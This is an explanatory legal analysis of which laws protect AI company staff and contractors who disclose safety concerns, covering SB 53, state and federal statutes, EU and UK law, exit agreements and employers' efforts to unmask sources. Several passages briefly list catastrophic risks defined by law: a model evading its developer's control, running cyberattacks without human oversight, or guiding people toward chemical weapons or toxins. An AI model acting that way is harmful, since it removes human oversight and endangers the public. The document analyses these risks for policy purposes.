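AI companies say much less about how they search for leakers than about how they protect model weights. Meta confirmed in February 2025 that it had dismissed about 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company and said it expected to dismiss more. It did not explain how it had identified them. In July 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had told workers who train its chatbot to install software that tracks the websites and applications they use. xAI said the software was for managing their work, but its records could also help the company search for a source.

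There is no clear public evidence that any leading AI company fingerprints its internal documents, and the published accounts of OpenAI's searches do not mention it. This is only weak evidence that companies don't do it, because fingerprinting works best on employees who don't suspect it, and firms such as EchoMark sell software for it.

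## Which safety disclosures does the law protect?

OpenAI maintains that its three dismissals in 2026 had nothing to do with safety concerns. Even if a court disagreed, a researcher who sued would still have to show that the law protects disclosing that information to the person they told. No American law protects safety warnings in general. Each statute protects certain people who report certain problems to certain recipients, and someone who meets only two of those conditions is usually not protected.

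The laws differ in who can claim protection, what a whistleblower may report and to whom, how sure they have to be, and what they can win if the employer retaliates.

### California's SB 53

Many leading American AI companies have their headquarters in California. The state's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor signed that September, regulates frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties, such as publishing and following a safety framework.

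Employees may not know whether SB 53 applies to their employer, because companies seldom publish how much computing power they use. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, lists only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers as of January 2026. More are probably known now.

The act's main protection is for a "covered employee", someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI points out that courts could read this definition broadly or narrowly. Harmful theft of model weights is one type of critical safety incident, so a broad reading might include everyone who works on information security. A narrow reading might include only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risks.

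A covered employee may report that the developer has broken the act's transparency rules. The employee may also report something lawful, but only if it poses a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident in which it does one of these things:

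- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

This leaves out many serious dangers. A risk of killing 40 people doesn't qualify, and neither does a risk to hundreds of people if the harm would come in separate, smaller incidents. LawAI notes that a cyberattack of any size doesn't count if a person directs the model to carry it out. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* gives the example of an employee who discovers that a company's models can create emotional attachments and contribute to psychotic episodes. Those dangers would probably not qualify either.

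The act can protect a disclosure before any harm has happened, although San Francisco Public Press, which investigated how the bill changed before it passed, reports that harm must usually have happened first. The confusion seems to come from the definition of a critical safety incident, most of which requires actual harm. But that definition determines which employees the act covers, while the dangers they may report depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, which includes possible future harm.

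The permitted recipients are California's attorney general, any federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list excludes journalists, outside evaluators, and California's Office of Emergency Services, even though companies have to send that office their incident reports under the same act. According to LawAI, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if a danger breaks no law, so a protected report may still not lead to any action.

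The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" what they report, so an honest and reasonable mistake can still be protected. In a lawsuit, they first have to show that the report probably contributed to their dismissal or other harm. The developer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. This is a demanding test for a company that says it dismissed someone for mishandling information.

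A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the employer's conduct would discourage other employees from reporting. An appeal does not suspend the order. An employee who wins can recover legal fees as well as the ordinary remedies in California employment law. But the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking the transparency rules. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, $10,000 is 0.002% of that revenue.

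Large frontier developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report internally. The developer must update the employee every month on its investigation. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom an employee has accused.

Employees may use this channel if they report in good faith, but to be protected against retaliation they need "reasonable cause", which is a harder standard to meet. LawAI warns that someone could report an honest but poorly supported concern, lose their anonymity and then have no claim under this part of the act.

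### The dispute over contractors and outside evaluators

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and every employee. San Francisco Public Press found that amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 narrowed the list to employees in safety roles. An expert panel convened by the governor had recommended covering contractors and third parties as well.

Critics say SB 53's whistleblower protections exclude many of the people most likely to see a danger. AI companies often use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that independent evaluation organisations are the best placed to oversee models because they don't have a developer's conflicts of interest. The final act does not protect staff at these organisations, even if they take a concern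 to the developer's board. San Francisco Public Press reports that federal laws for the aviation, car and rail industries cover contractors and a much wider range of safety hazards.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that AI companies worried about bad publicity and the loss of trade secrets. Gandhi said that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly. LawAI sees another possible advantage in the narrow definition, because reports from people who work on these risks will probably be better informed.

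SB 53 protects disclosures to officials and people inside the company, not to the press, which weakens the trade secrets argument for excluding contractors. Reports to the attorney general are exempt from California's public records law. The attorney general may share a report with other parts of government but must first consider trade secrets and security. A contractor who sends a test result to that office therefore puts the company's secrets at little more risk than an employee who sends the same result. Excluding contractors probably reduces the number of unfair reports, but the requirement of reasonable cause already deals with many of those.

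Some contractors may still be protected. LawAI suggests that those who work full-time for one company on long contracts could argue in court that they are really employees. A red-teamer might have a good case, but would find out whether the court agrees only after losing the work.

### General whistleblower laws in California, New York and Illinois

California employees outside safety roles can still use Labor Code section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports illegal conduct. SB 53 made it illegal for a developer to make a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, ignore its own safety framework or fail to report an incident on time, so the law now protects reports of these violations too. For most staff, this is probably a bigger gain than the special protection for covered employees.

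Section 1102.5 also forbids retaliation against someone the employer believes has made, or is about to make, a protected report. If a company searching for a source wrongly identifies an employee from an access log, that employee could therefore sue, provided the company suspected a report to an agency or a manager and not a leak to a newspaper. SB 53's own ban, by contrast, refers only to retaliation for disclosing.

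| Question | California, section 1102.5 | New York, Labor Law section 740 | Illinois Whistleblower Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection? | Employees | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | Employees, and contractors who don't meet the state's test for running an independent business |
| What may they report? | Violations of law | Violations of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | The same, plus dangers to employees |
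| To whom? | A government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate | A supervisor or a public body | A government agency, a supervisor, an officer or a board member, among others |
| How sure must they be? | Reasonable cause to believe | Reasonable belief | Good-faith belief |
| What can they win? | Damages, court orders and a penalty of up to $10,000 | Their job back, lost pay, a penalty of up to $10,000 and sometimes punitive damages | Their job back, lost pay with interest and up to $10,000 in extra damages |

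New York's new frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, relies on section 740 to protect whistleblowers. Section 740 covers disclosures about dangers even when no law has been broken, and it sets no minimum number of victims. But an employee generally has to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body. There are exceptions, for example if the danger is imminent or the employee reasonably expects the employer to destroy evidence.

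Sayidali and colleagues write that states mostly protect only reports of illegal conduct, and they name New York as the exception. Illinois is another, because it amended its general whistleblower law, effective January 2025, to cover reports of substantial and specific dangers. Employees there can rely on that law regardless of what protection SB 315, the state's newer frontier AI act, may add. These statutes mainly help people who work in the state that passed them, so an engineer in San Francisco usually cannot rely on New York's law.

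### Securities law and Anthropic's stock market listing

No single federal law protects all whistleblowers at private companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* collects many separate provisions, each limited to its own subject. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act, for instance, protects employees who oppose a practice that the act forbids. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers disclosures of substantial and specific dangers, but it protects only government employees.

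Anthropic's staff gained one of these specialised protections when the company's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe to be fraud against shareholders, certain other kinds of fraud or breaches of Securities and Exchange Commission rules. They may report to a federal agency, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate. An employee must file a complaint with the Labor Department within 180 days, and one who wins can get the job back, lost pay with interest and compensation for costs.

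This law is useful mainly when a company misleads investors about safety, because a dangerous model is not in itself securities fraud. Suppose a listed AI company claims in its annual report that it monitors all internal use of its models, but an engineer knows that it monitors only half. The engineer might reasonably believe that the claim deceives investors about something important, and section 806 would then protect a report to a manager. If the company had described the gap honestly, the engineer would have nothing to report under this law, however dangerous the gap was.

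Before the listing, Anthropic's staff already had some protection under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, because private companies can also commit securities fraud. Dodd-Frank bans retaliation and provides double back pay to employees who win their cases. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that this ban protects only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator. The listing therefore makes the most difference to employees who first raise a concern inside the company.

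Section 806 may also protect some people whom Anthropic does not employ. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Labor Department's narrow readings of the law led to the dismissal of over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress added subsidiaries in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that the law also covers employees of a listed company's contractors. An outside evaluator's employee might therefore be protected if the evaluator has a contract with Anthropic, but only for reporting the kinds of misconduct the law specifies.

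### AI companies with government contracts

Another federal statute protects employees of government contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger is lawful. They can report it to a member of Congress, an inspector general or a responsible manager, among others. A parallel law covers Defense Department contracts. San Francisco Public Press notes that the department announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, so some AI employees may have this protection without realising it.

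Relying on it would be risky, though. A company could argue that the danger must concern its government work, and there is no well-known case of a court applying either statute to a warning about an AI model.

Congress may soon strengthen the protection. According to FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors*, the House and Senate each passed a bill in 2026 to close loopholes in whistleblower protections for contractors' staff, but still had to agree on one version. Newsroom America lists the Senate's bill on the House floor schedule for 30 November.

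### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced S. 1792 in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, and it is not limited to frontier developers. They could report:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a security weakness that could let somebody steal state-of-the-art AI technology
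- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

The security provision would fit a concern like Leopold Aschenbrenner's warning that OpenAI was vulnerable to foreign spies. It would protect employees who report such a concern to regulators, law enforcement agencies, any member of Congress, a supervisor, or anyone working for the employer who has authority to deal with the problem. Employees would need only a reasonable belief that the problem exists.

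A whistleblower who suffers retaliation would complain to the Labor Department. If the department did not decide within 180 days, they could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. Remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay with interest, compensation and legal fees. No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not require private arbitration first.

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law for federal employees, so courts have had decades to interpret it. They consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. A general fear that AI is advancing too quickly would probably not be specific enough. A test showing that a particular model gives beginners working instructions for a nerve agent might qualify, even if the likely number of victims was well below 50. According to OnLabor, its example of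 psychotic episodes would also qualify. LawAI describes this protection for reporting dangers that break no law as the bill's most important feature.

S. 1792 would not protect a report of a danger alone. Gitau and colleagues object that whistleblowers would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company responded inadequately, and the bill does not define an appropriate response. A company that set up a working group or added a weak filter could claim to have responded. They recommend deleting the language about the company's response, which they say has no precedent in federal whistleblower law.

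The bill as introduced also leaves a gap for violations of state law. An employee who told an official that a developer had broken SB 53 would need to show that the same conduct also broke a federal law or involved a substantial danger. Gitau and colleagues would protect reports of violations of state AI laws. They would also presume retaliation if an employer punished someone within 90 days of a report, and fine organisations up to 1% of worldwide revenue. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum fine would be $5 million, 500 times California's penalty.

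Even double back pay may be worth less than it seems, because AI companies pay much of their senior employees' compensation in shares and the bill does not explicitly address unvested shares. The bill also does not mention immigration status, although employees who lose their jobs can also lose their visas.

Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. S. 1792 already included contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with adding them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) shows that lawmakers were still trying to shape the defence bill at the end of November, and it was not clear whether the whistleblower amendment would survive. S. 1792 will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress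 ends on 3 January 2027.

### Other bills in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that they wanted more uniform rules across the country and had not formally introduced the bill. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office describes remedies for employees and contractors that are close to those in S. 1792, but only if they report a violation of federal AI law. Reporting a dangerous test result does not appear to qualify if no such law was broken.

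For three years, the draft would also have overridden state laws specifically about developing AI models, but not general laws. This could have suspended many of the SB 53 duties whose breach California employees can now report, though section 1102.5 would have stayed in force.

The two representatives followed it in July with *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which defines catastrophic risk using California's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. The July bill appears to have dropped the earlier draft's whistleblower protections, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, praises.

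Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor, and there are now two more bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three as of 4 December.

| Bill | Main idea | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations check models, with no binding federal safety standards | Not law |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model | Not law |
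| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators work inside AI companies and models must meet federal standards | Discussion draft |

Whistleblower protection has played little part in the debate about these bills. Hashim and colleagues do not list it among the bills' main features. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, describes the SAFE AI Act's safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties, but no protection for employees who report. Any of the three bills would give insiders more violations to report by creating new federal duties for companies, but those duties would not by themselves protect an employee who reports a breach. All three bills would leave stronger state laws in force.

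*AI bill would crack down deepfake distribution and protect whistleblowers*, from Rep. Lieu's office, describes a broader bill that would protect people who report AI safety risks or violations. Obernolte supports this bill.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU Whistleblower Directive, which member states implement through their own laws, covers almost anyone who learns of a breach through work. That includes employees, freelancers, board members, shareholders, job applicants and the staff of contractors and suppliers. It also protects people who help the whistleblower, and colleagues or relatives who might face retaliation because of the report.

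Since 2 August 2026, the directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. An employee may report a reasonable suspicion that a breach has happened or is very likely to happen. Conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule also counts as a breach, even if it does not plainly violate the rule.

The EU whistleblower directive doesn't protect reports of dangers that break no law, but the AI Act leaves fewer dangers in that category. It requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Ignoring a dangerous test result for such a model may therefore be illegal. This is less clear if the result comes from an early, unreleased model, because the act has a research exemption.

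Whistleblowers can report through an internal channel, which companies with at least 50 workers must normally have, or go straight to an authority. They can also use the EU AI Office's own reporting tool. A company has seven days to acknowledge an internal report and three months after that to tell the reporter what it has done or plans to do. Going public has protection in any of these situations:

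- the person reported to an authority, with or without an internal report first, and nobody took appropriate action in time
- they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest
- they have reasonable grounds to fear retaliation if they go to the authority, or to expect that it won't deal with the breach properly, for instance because somebody may destroy the evidence

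Under the directive, a whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true. Someone who reports or goes public anonymously keeps the same protection if the employer later identifies them, which is important when access logs can reveal who they are. In court, the whistleblower has to show that they made a protected report and then suffered harm. The court then presumes retaliation unless the employer proves that it had a good reason for its actions. SB 53 places a heavier burden on the employee, who first has to show that the report contributed to the harm. The directive also requires interim relief and full compensation, but the details vary between countries.

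The directive is of limited use to staff outside the EU. A researcher in Paris can sue an American employer under French law. A researcher in San Francisco may send the AI Office information about a model on sale in Europe, and Ganz and Koch expect some Americans to do so if their own government lacks the expertise. But if the company fires the researcher for it, whether the dismissal was legal will normally depend on American law.

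British law protects workers, including many contractors but not people who truly run their own business. Under the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, they may report that somebody's health or safety is likely to be in danger, even if nobody has broken the law. They must reasonably believe that the danger is likely and that reporting it is in the public interest. Telling an employer or a regulator is the safest course. Workers may also tell someone else, including a journalist, if they reasonably believe the information is substantially true, they are not acting for personal gain, and telling that person is reasonable in the circumstances. Usually they must also have raised the matter before or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. Employment tribunals can award unlimited compensation. The law is relevant to Google DeepMind, a major AI developer with its headquarters in London.

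### A contractor who tells an outside evaluator

Suppose a freelance tester working remotely for a large American AI company finds that an unreleased model can guide a beginner through making a toxin that might kill 20 people. The company has broken no law. She tells an evaluator at an independent organisation testing the same model, and the company ends her contract when it finds out.

Her protection depends on where she works and which law applies.

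| Law | Does it cover her? | Does the danger qualify? | May she tell the evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Only if a court treats her as an employee | No, 20 deaths is below the threshold | No |
| California, section 1102.5 | Only if a court treats her as an employee | No | No |
| New York | Yes | Probably | No |
| Illinois | Possibly | Probably | Possibly |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Uncertain | No, unless the company misled investors | Probably not |
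| Federal contractor law | Uncertain | Possibly | No |
| S. 1792 (not in force) | Yes | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | Probably not |
| EU directive | Yes | Only if it involves a breach of EU law | No |
| United Kingdom | Probably | Yes, if she reasonably thinks harm is likely | Possibly |

She could lose in California on all three points. In New York, the main problem would be whom she told. If she had told the company about the toxin and then gone to a public body, she would have had a good claim.

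Unusually, Illinois law also protects disclosures to a supervisor at an organisation that has a contract with the employer, if that supervisor makes the employer aware of them. The tester might qualify if she told a supervisor at the evaluation organisation rather than a junior colleague. But the company would have to learn of her report, which could also reveal her name.

In Britain, she could argue that the evaluator was a reasonable person to tell, especially if the company had already ignored her. She would still need to reasonably believe that the danger was likely to harm someone. British tribunals have read "likely" to mean more probable than not, so one bad test result may not be enough.

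A permanent employee may also lack protection when disclosing to an outside evaluator. Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI dismissed him over his communication with the evaluator METR, may well have been a covered employee under SB 53, but METR is not one of the act's permitted recipients. S. 1792 is slightly more flexible because its permitted recipients include an "individual working for the employer" with authority to investigate. A lawyer might argue that this includes a hired evaluator, though probably not one who tests the model under an unpaid partnership.

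If the evaluator who hears about the toxin takes the tester's warning to California's attorney general, SB 53 does not protect him, and a secrecy agreement may forbid him from doing so. S. 1792 would not protect him from the AI company either if the company does not pay him for his work. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, and protecting people who lawfully help someone else report. Those changes would help the evaluator take the warning to a regulator, but they would not clearly protect the tester for telling him.

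## May an AI company forbid disclosure or try to unmask the source?

An AI company may make its staff promise to keep its secrets, and nearly all do. It generally cannot enforce that promise against a report the law protects, such as an engineer's letter to a regulator about securities fraud. A company may also look for the source of a leak. Few laws forbid the search itself, but it becomes legally risky if it targets someone who made a protected report.

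### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from revealing confidential information (non-disclosure) and from criticizing the company (non-disparagement), even if the criticism was true and used only public facts. Vox journalist Kelsey Piper obtained a copy and wrote, in a passage quoted on programmer Simon Willison's blog, that the ban on criticism lasted for life and that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. According to Gizmodo, some people had only a week to decide.

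Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's exit documents. In a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces, he says the paperwork made clear that he would lose his equity within 60 days. Sayidali and colleagues put its value at nearly $2 million. He and his wife decided that his freedom to criticise the company later was worth more. Leopold Aschenbrenner says he also gave up equity, worth close to $1 million, by refusing to sign the exit documents after OpenAI dismissed him.

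A lifelong ban on criticism can silence people who discover a problem only after they leave. An engineer might sign the agreement in good faith and learn two years later that a safety test she worked on had missed something serious.

After Vox published its story, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes his apology. Gizmodo notes that Altman had reportedly signed some of the documents containing such provisions.

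OpenAI then removed the non-disparagement language from its standard exit papers and told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that OpenAI released former employees from their existing clauses unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. Former employees still had to keep OpenAI's confidential information secret.

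### The "Right to Warn" letter

Kokotajlo and 12 others published their open letter on 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI announced these changes. Six of them signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues asked AI companies to:

- drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not punish critics through their equity
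- set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- let staff raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

The last request was the most controversial. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, replied that it would let safety staff disclose whatever they thought right, and that leaks from leading AI companies could be dangerous. He thought companies had tolerated their staff often worrying about AI in public because those staff kept confidential information to themselves. He would have accepted a narrower right to discuss risks without revealing confidential information.

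The letter is more cautious than Achiam suggests. Its signatories accept that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should try an adequate anonymous process first, once one exists. But under the letter's wording, the person who wants to publish could well be the one who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. A weakness of Achiam's alternative is that a warning without evidence is easy to ignore. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories offered few specifics, but noted that their secrecy agreements might be the reason.

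### SEC Rule 21F-17

The best-known American rule against agreements that silence whistleblowers is Rule 21F-17 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). As set out in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, it bars anyone from taking "any action to impede" a person from contacting SEC staff directly about a possible securities violation. This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement. The rule exempts some information covered by lawyers' duties to their clients.

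In July 2024, lawyers for one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the SEC about a complaint under these rules. The letter, which their law firm summarises in KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), alleged that OpenAI's agreements had:

- banned disparagement without exempting reports to the SEC
- required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities
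- made staff keep secret the agreements that contained these violations
- made staff give up the rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers

The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a non-disclosure clause, fine the company for each improper contract and make it tell past and present staff about their rights. Senator Grassley (2024), who later introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, asked Altman how many employees had requested permission to speak to federal authorities and whether OpenAI had given it. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over the complaint.

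The SEC can act on an agreement's wording alone, without proving that it silenced anyone. White (2017), a lawyer who reviewed the early cases, found that in most of them the SEC never alleged that anybody had been stopped from reporting. Five companies settled such cases in 2023, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Expert Q&A SEC Scrutiny of Employment Agreements and Policies*. After seven more settlements, Bishop, in *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority?*, asked whether the SEC had gone beyond its powers. Settlements leave that question unlitigated, but Proskauer, a law firm, describes one federal case in New York that reached a judge, about an online auction business whose agreements stopped investors from talking to the SEC.

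The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones, but only to communication with the SEC about securities law. If an AI company lied to investors about how it monitors its models, an employee could tell the SEC despite any secrecy agreement. The rule would not help the same employee tell another agency that a model gives working instructions for a nerve agent. Only the SEC can enforce the rule. Employees cannot sue under it because, as LexBlog points out, it creates no private right of action.

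California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make or enforce a contract that prevents covered employees from making the disclosures the act protects. British law voids any agreement to the extent that it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. Nobody can sign away their rights under the EU Whistleblower Directive. All three cover only protected reports, so a company can still enforce an ordinary secrecy agreement against an employee who gives a newspaper the design of a new model.

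### Immunity for disclosing trade secrets

A company can also sue over the disclosure of a trade secret even without a contract, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. Since 2016, a federal law, 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), has given whistleblowers some immunity from both. Nobody is liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Whistleblowers can also include the secret in a court filing made under seal, which keeps it from the public.

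The official can be federal, state or local, and the violation only has to be suspected, so an employee who turns out to be wrong can still have immunity. Employers must mention the immunity, or a policy that explains it, in their secrecy agreements with employees, contractors and consultants. In a federal trade secret case, an employer cannot claim extra damages or legal fees from someone it didn't notify this way.

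However, the law does not cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators, or reports of a danger that breaks no law. It gives immunity only from trade secret claims, so a company might still sue for breach of contract. It also does not protect someone who broke into a system to get the information.

An employee may have to claim the immunity in court. In 2016, the insurer Unum sued an employee, Timothy Loftus, who had taken company documents and given them to his lawyer. Loftus asked a federal court in Massachusetts to dismiss the trade secret claim because of the immunity. The judge refused, since it was not yet clear which documents Loftus had taken or whether he would use them only to report a violation.

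### When taking documents is protected

An employee's right to tell a regulator about a dangerous test does not necessarily include a right to copy the test report. American courts have no single rule about this, but they usually consider whether the documents are relevant to the suspected wrongdoing, how many the employee took, how the employee obtained them and who received them. Some also consider whether the employee could have preserved the evidence in another way.

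Joyce Quinlan was a human resources director at Curtiss-Wright, an engineering company in New Jersey. She believed the company had promoted a less qualified man over her because of her sex, and she copied about 1,800 pages of its files for her lawyers. The company fired her after one of the lawyers used the man's performance review to question a witness. The trial judge told the jury that the company could lawfully fire her for taking documents but not for her lawyer's use of the review in the case. The jury found in her favour, and in 2010 the state's Supreme Court upheld the verdict.

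Mary Cafasso suspected her employer, a General Dynamics subsidiary in Arizona, of cheating the government out of rights to new inventions. Before she left, she copied almost 11 gigabytes of data. She sued the company for fraud and lost, and it won a claim against her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. A federal appeals court upheld both results in 2011. The court left open whether whistleblowers might sometimes be excused for breaking such an agreement, but said they would have to show that taking the documents was reasonably necessary, which Cafasso could not do because she had taken far too much.

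| Question | Quinlan | Cafasso |
|---|---|---|
| Were the documents relevant? | The review was directly relevant to her claim | Many were not |
| How much did she take? | About 1,800 pages | Almost 11 gigabytes |
| How did she get them? | Through her normal access at work | She copied them in bulk before leaving |
| What were they for? | Her lawyers' use in a discrimination case | Her own fraud lawsuit |
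| Result | She won, although taking them was not clearly protected | She had to answer for breach of contract |

Neither case was about AI or public safety, and Quinlan's is binding only in New Jersey. Cafasso's is more relevant to most AI companies because the same appeals court covers California. An employee who receives a three-page summary of a failed test for her work and gives it to a regulator is in a much stronger position than one who downloads the whole evaluation folder. But three pages may not convince the regulator, especially if the company says later tests went well. The law therefore pushes employees to choose their evidence before they know what an investigator will need.

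The EU directive is clearer. Whistleblowers who meet its conditions are not liable for how they acquired or accessed the information, unless doing so was itself a crime, such as hacking or trespassing. According to the directive's preamble, this protection covers copying documents or taking them off the premises in breach of a contract. Whistleblowers are also not liable for breaking a secrecy agreement if they had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach of law.

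### Laws against unmasking a whistleblower

The EU directive also requires an employer to keep a reporter's identity secret. Only staff authorised to receive or follow up reports may know it, unless the reporter explicitly agrees. The duty extends to any information that could directly or indirectly reveal who the reporter is. An access log that shows who opened a test report an hour before a complaint arrived would probably qualify. The identity may be disclosed in investigations by authorities and in court cases if the law requires it and disclosure is proportionate. Member states must punish breaches, and in France the maximum penalty is two years in prison and a €30,000 fine.

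The directive prohibits revealing a whistleblower's identity but does not expressly forbid an employer from trying to discover it. A company that quietly compares an anonymous complaint with employees' emails to identify the writer might argue that it has disclosed nothing. That argument would be hard to sustain once the investigators gave the name to a manager, and the search itself could still break data protection law.

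American law tends to treat the same conduct as retaliation. Anthony Menendez, an accountant at the oil services company Halliburton, reported concerns about its accounts to the SEC in 2005. When the SEC told Halliburton to keep its documents, the company's lawyers inferred that he was the source, and an email identified him to his colleagues, who began to avoid him. In 2014, a federal appeals court held that exposing him was retaliation under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. He received $30,000. The ruling could help Anthropic's staff, whom the act now covers.

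In another case, the SEC punished a bank for trying to identify a whistleblower, without finding that it had identified the right person. In April 2015, the SEC asked HomeStreet, a Seattle bank, for documents about its accounting, and HomeStreet assumed that somebody had reported it. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of HomeStreet, Inc. and Darrell Van Amen* (2017), senior executives asked two people whether they were the whistleblower and, if not, who was. One of the two was an executive who later left the bank and needed it to pay his legal costs in the investigation. The bank's lawyer suggested that the payment might depend on whether he was the whistleblower, and repeatedly asked for confirmation that he was not.

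HomeStreet said it wanted the whistleblower's name to understand the SEC's investigation. The SEC knew of nobody who had been deterred from contacting it by the search, but still found that the bank had broken Rule 21F-17. HomeStreet paid $500,000 to settle this and the accounting charges, without admitting or denying the findings. In the SEC's *Financial Company Charged With Improper Accounting and Impeding Whistleblowers* (2017), an SEC official said that companies that focus on finding the whistleblower are "severely missing the point". By this reasoning, an AI company that tried to find out who had reported to the SEC could break the rule even if it never succeeded.

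### The Barclays case

The most detailed public account of an attempt to unmask a whistleblower concerns Jes Staley, then chief executive of the British bank Barclays. On 21 June 2016, a board member received an anonymous letter from "John Q. Public", who claimed to be a shareholder. The letter criticised the hiring of a senior executive and Staley's handling of concerns about that person at a previous employer. Three days later, an office in New York received a second letter with similar concerns, supposedly from Barclays employees.

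According to the *Final Notice* (2018) from Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), Staley thought the first letter was a malicious attack by an outsider. On 28 June, he asked the bank's security team to identify the letter's author. The next day, senior colleagues advised him not to, because the letter might count as whistleblowing, and the search stopped.

On 8 July, the compliance department told him that the allegations about the hiring process appeared unsubstantiated. He took this to mean that the letter no longer counted as whistleblowing, and three days later he told the security team that he had clearance to continue. The team learned through contacts in the United States when and where somebody had bought the postage and what it cost. It tried to get video footage of the purchase but failed, and never identified the author.

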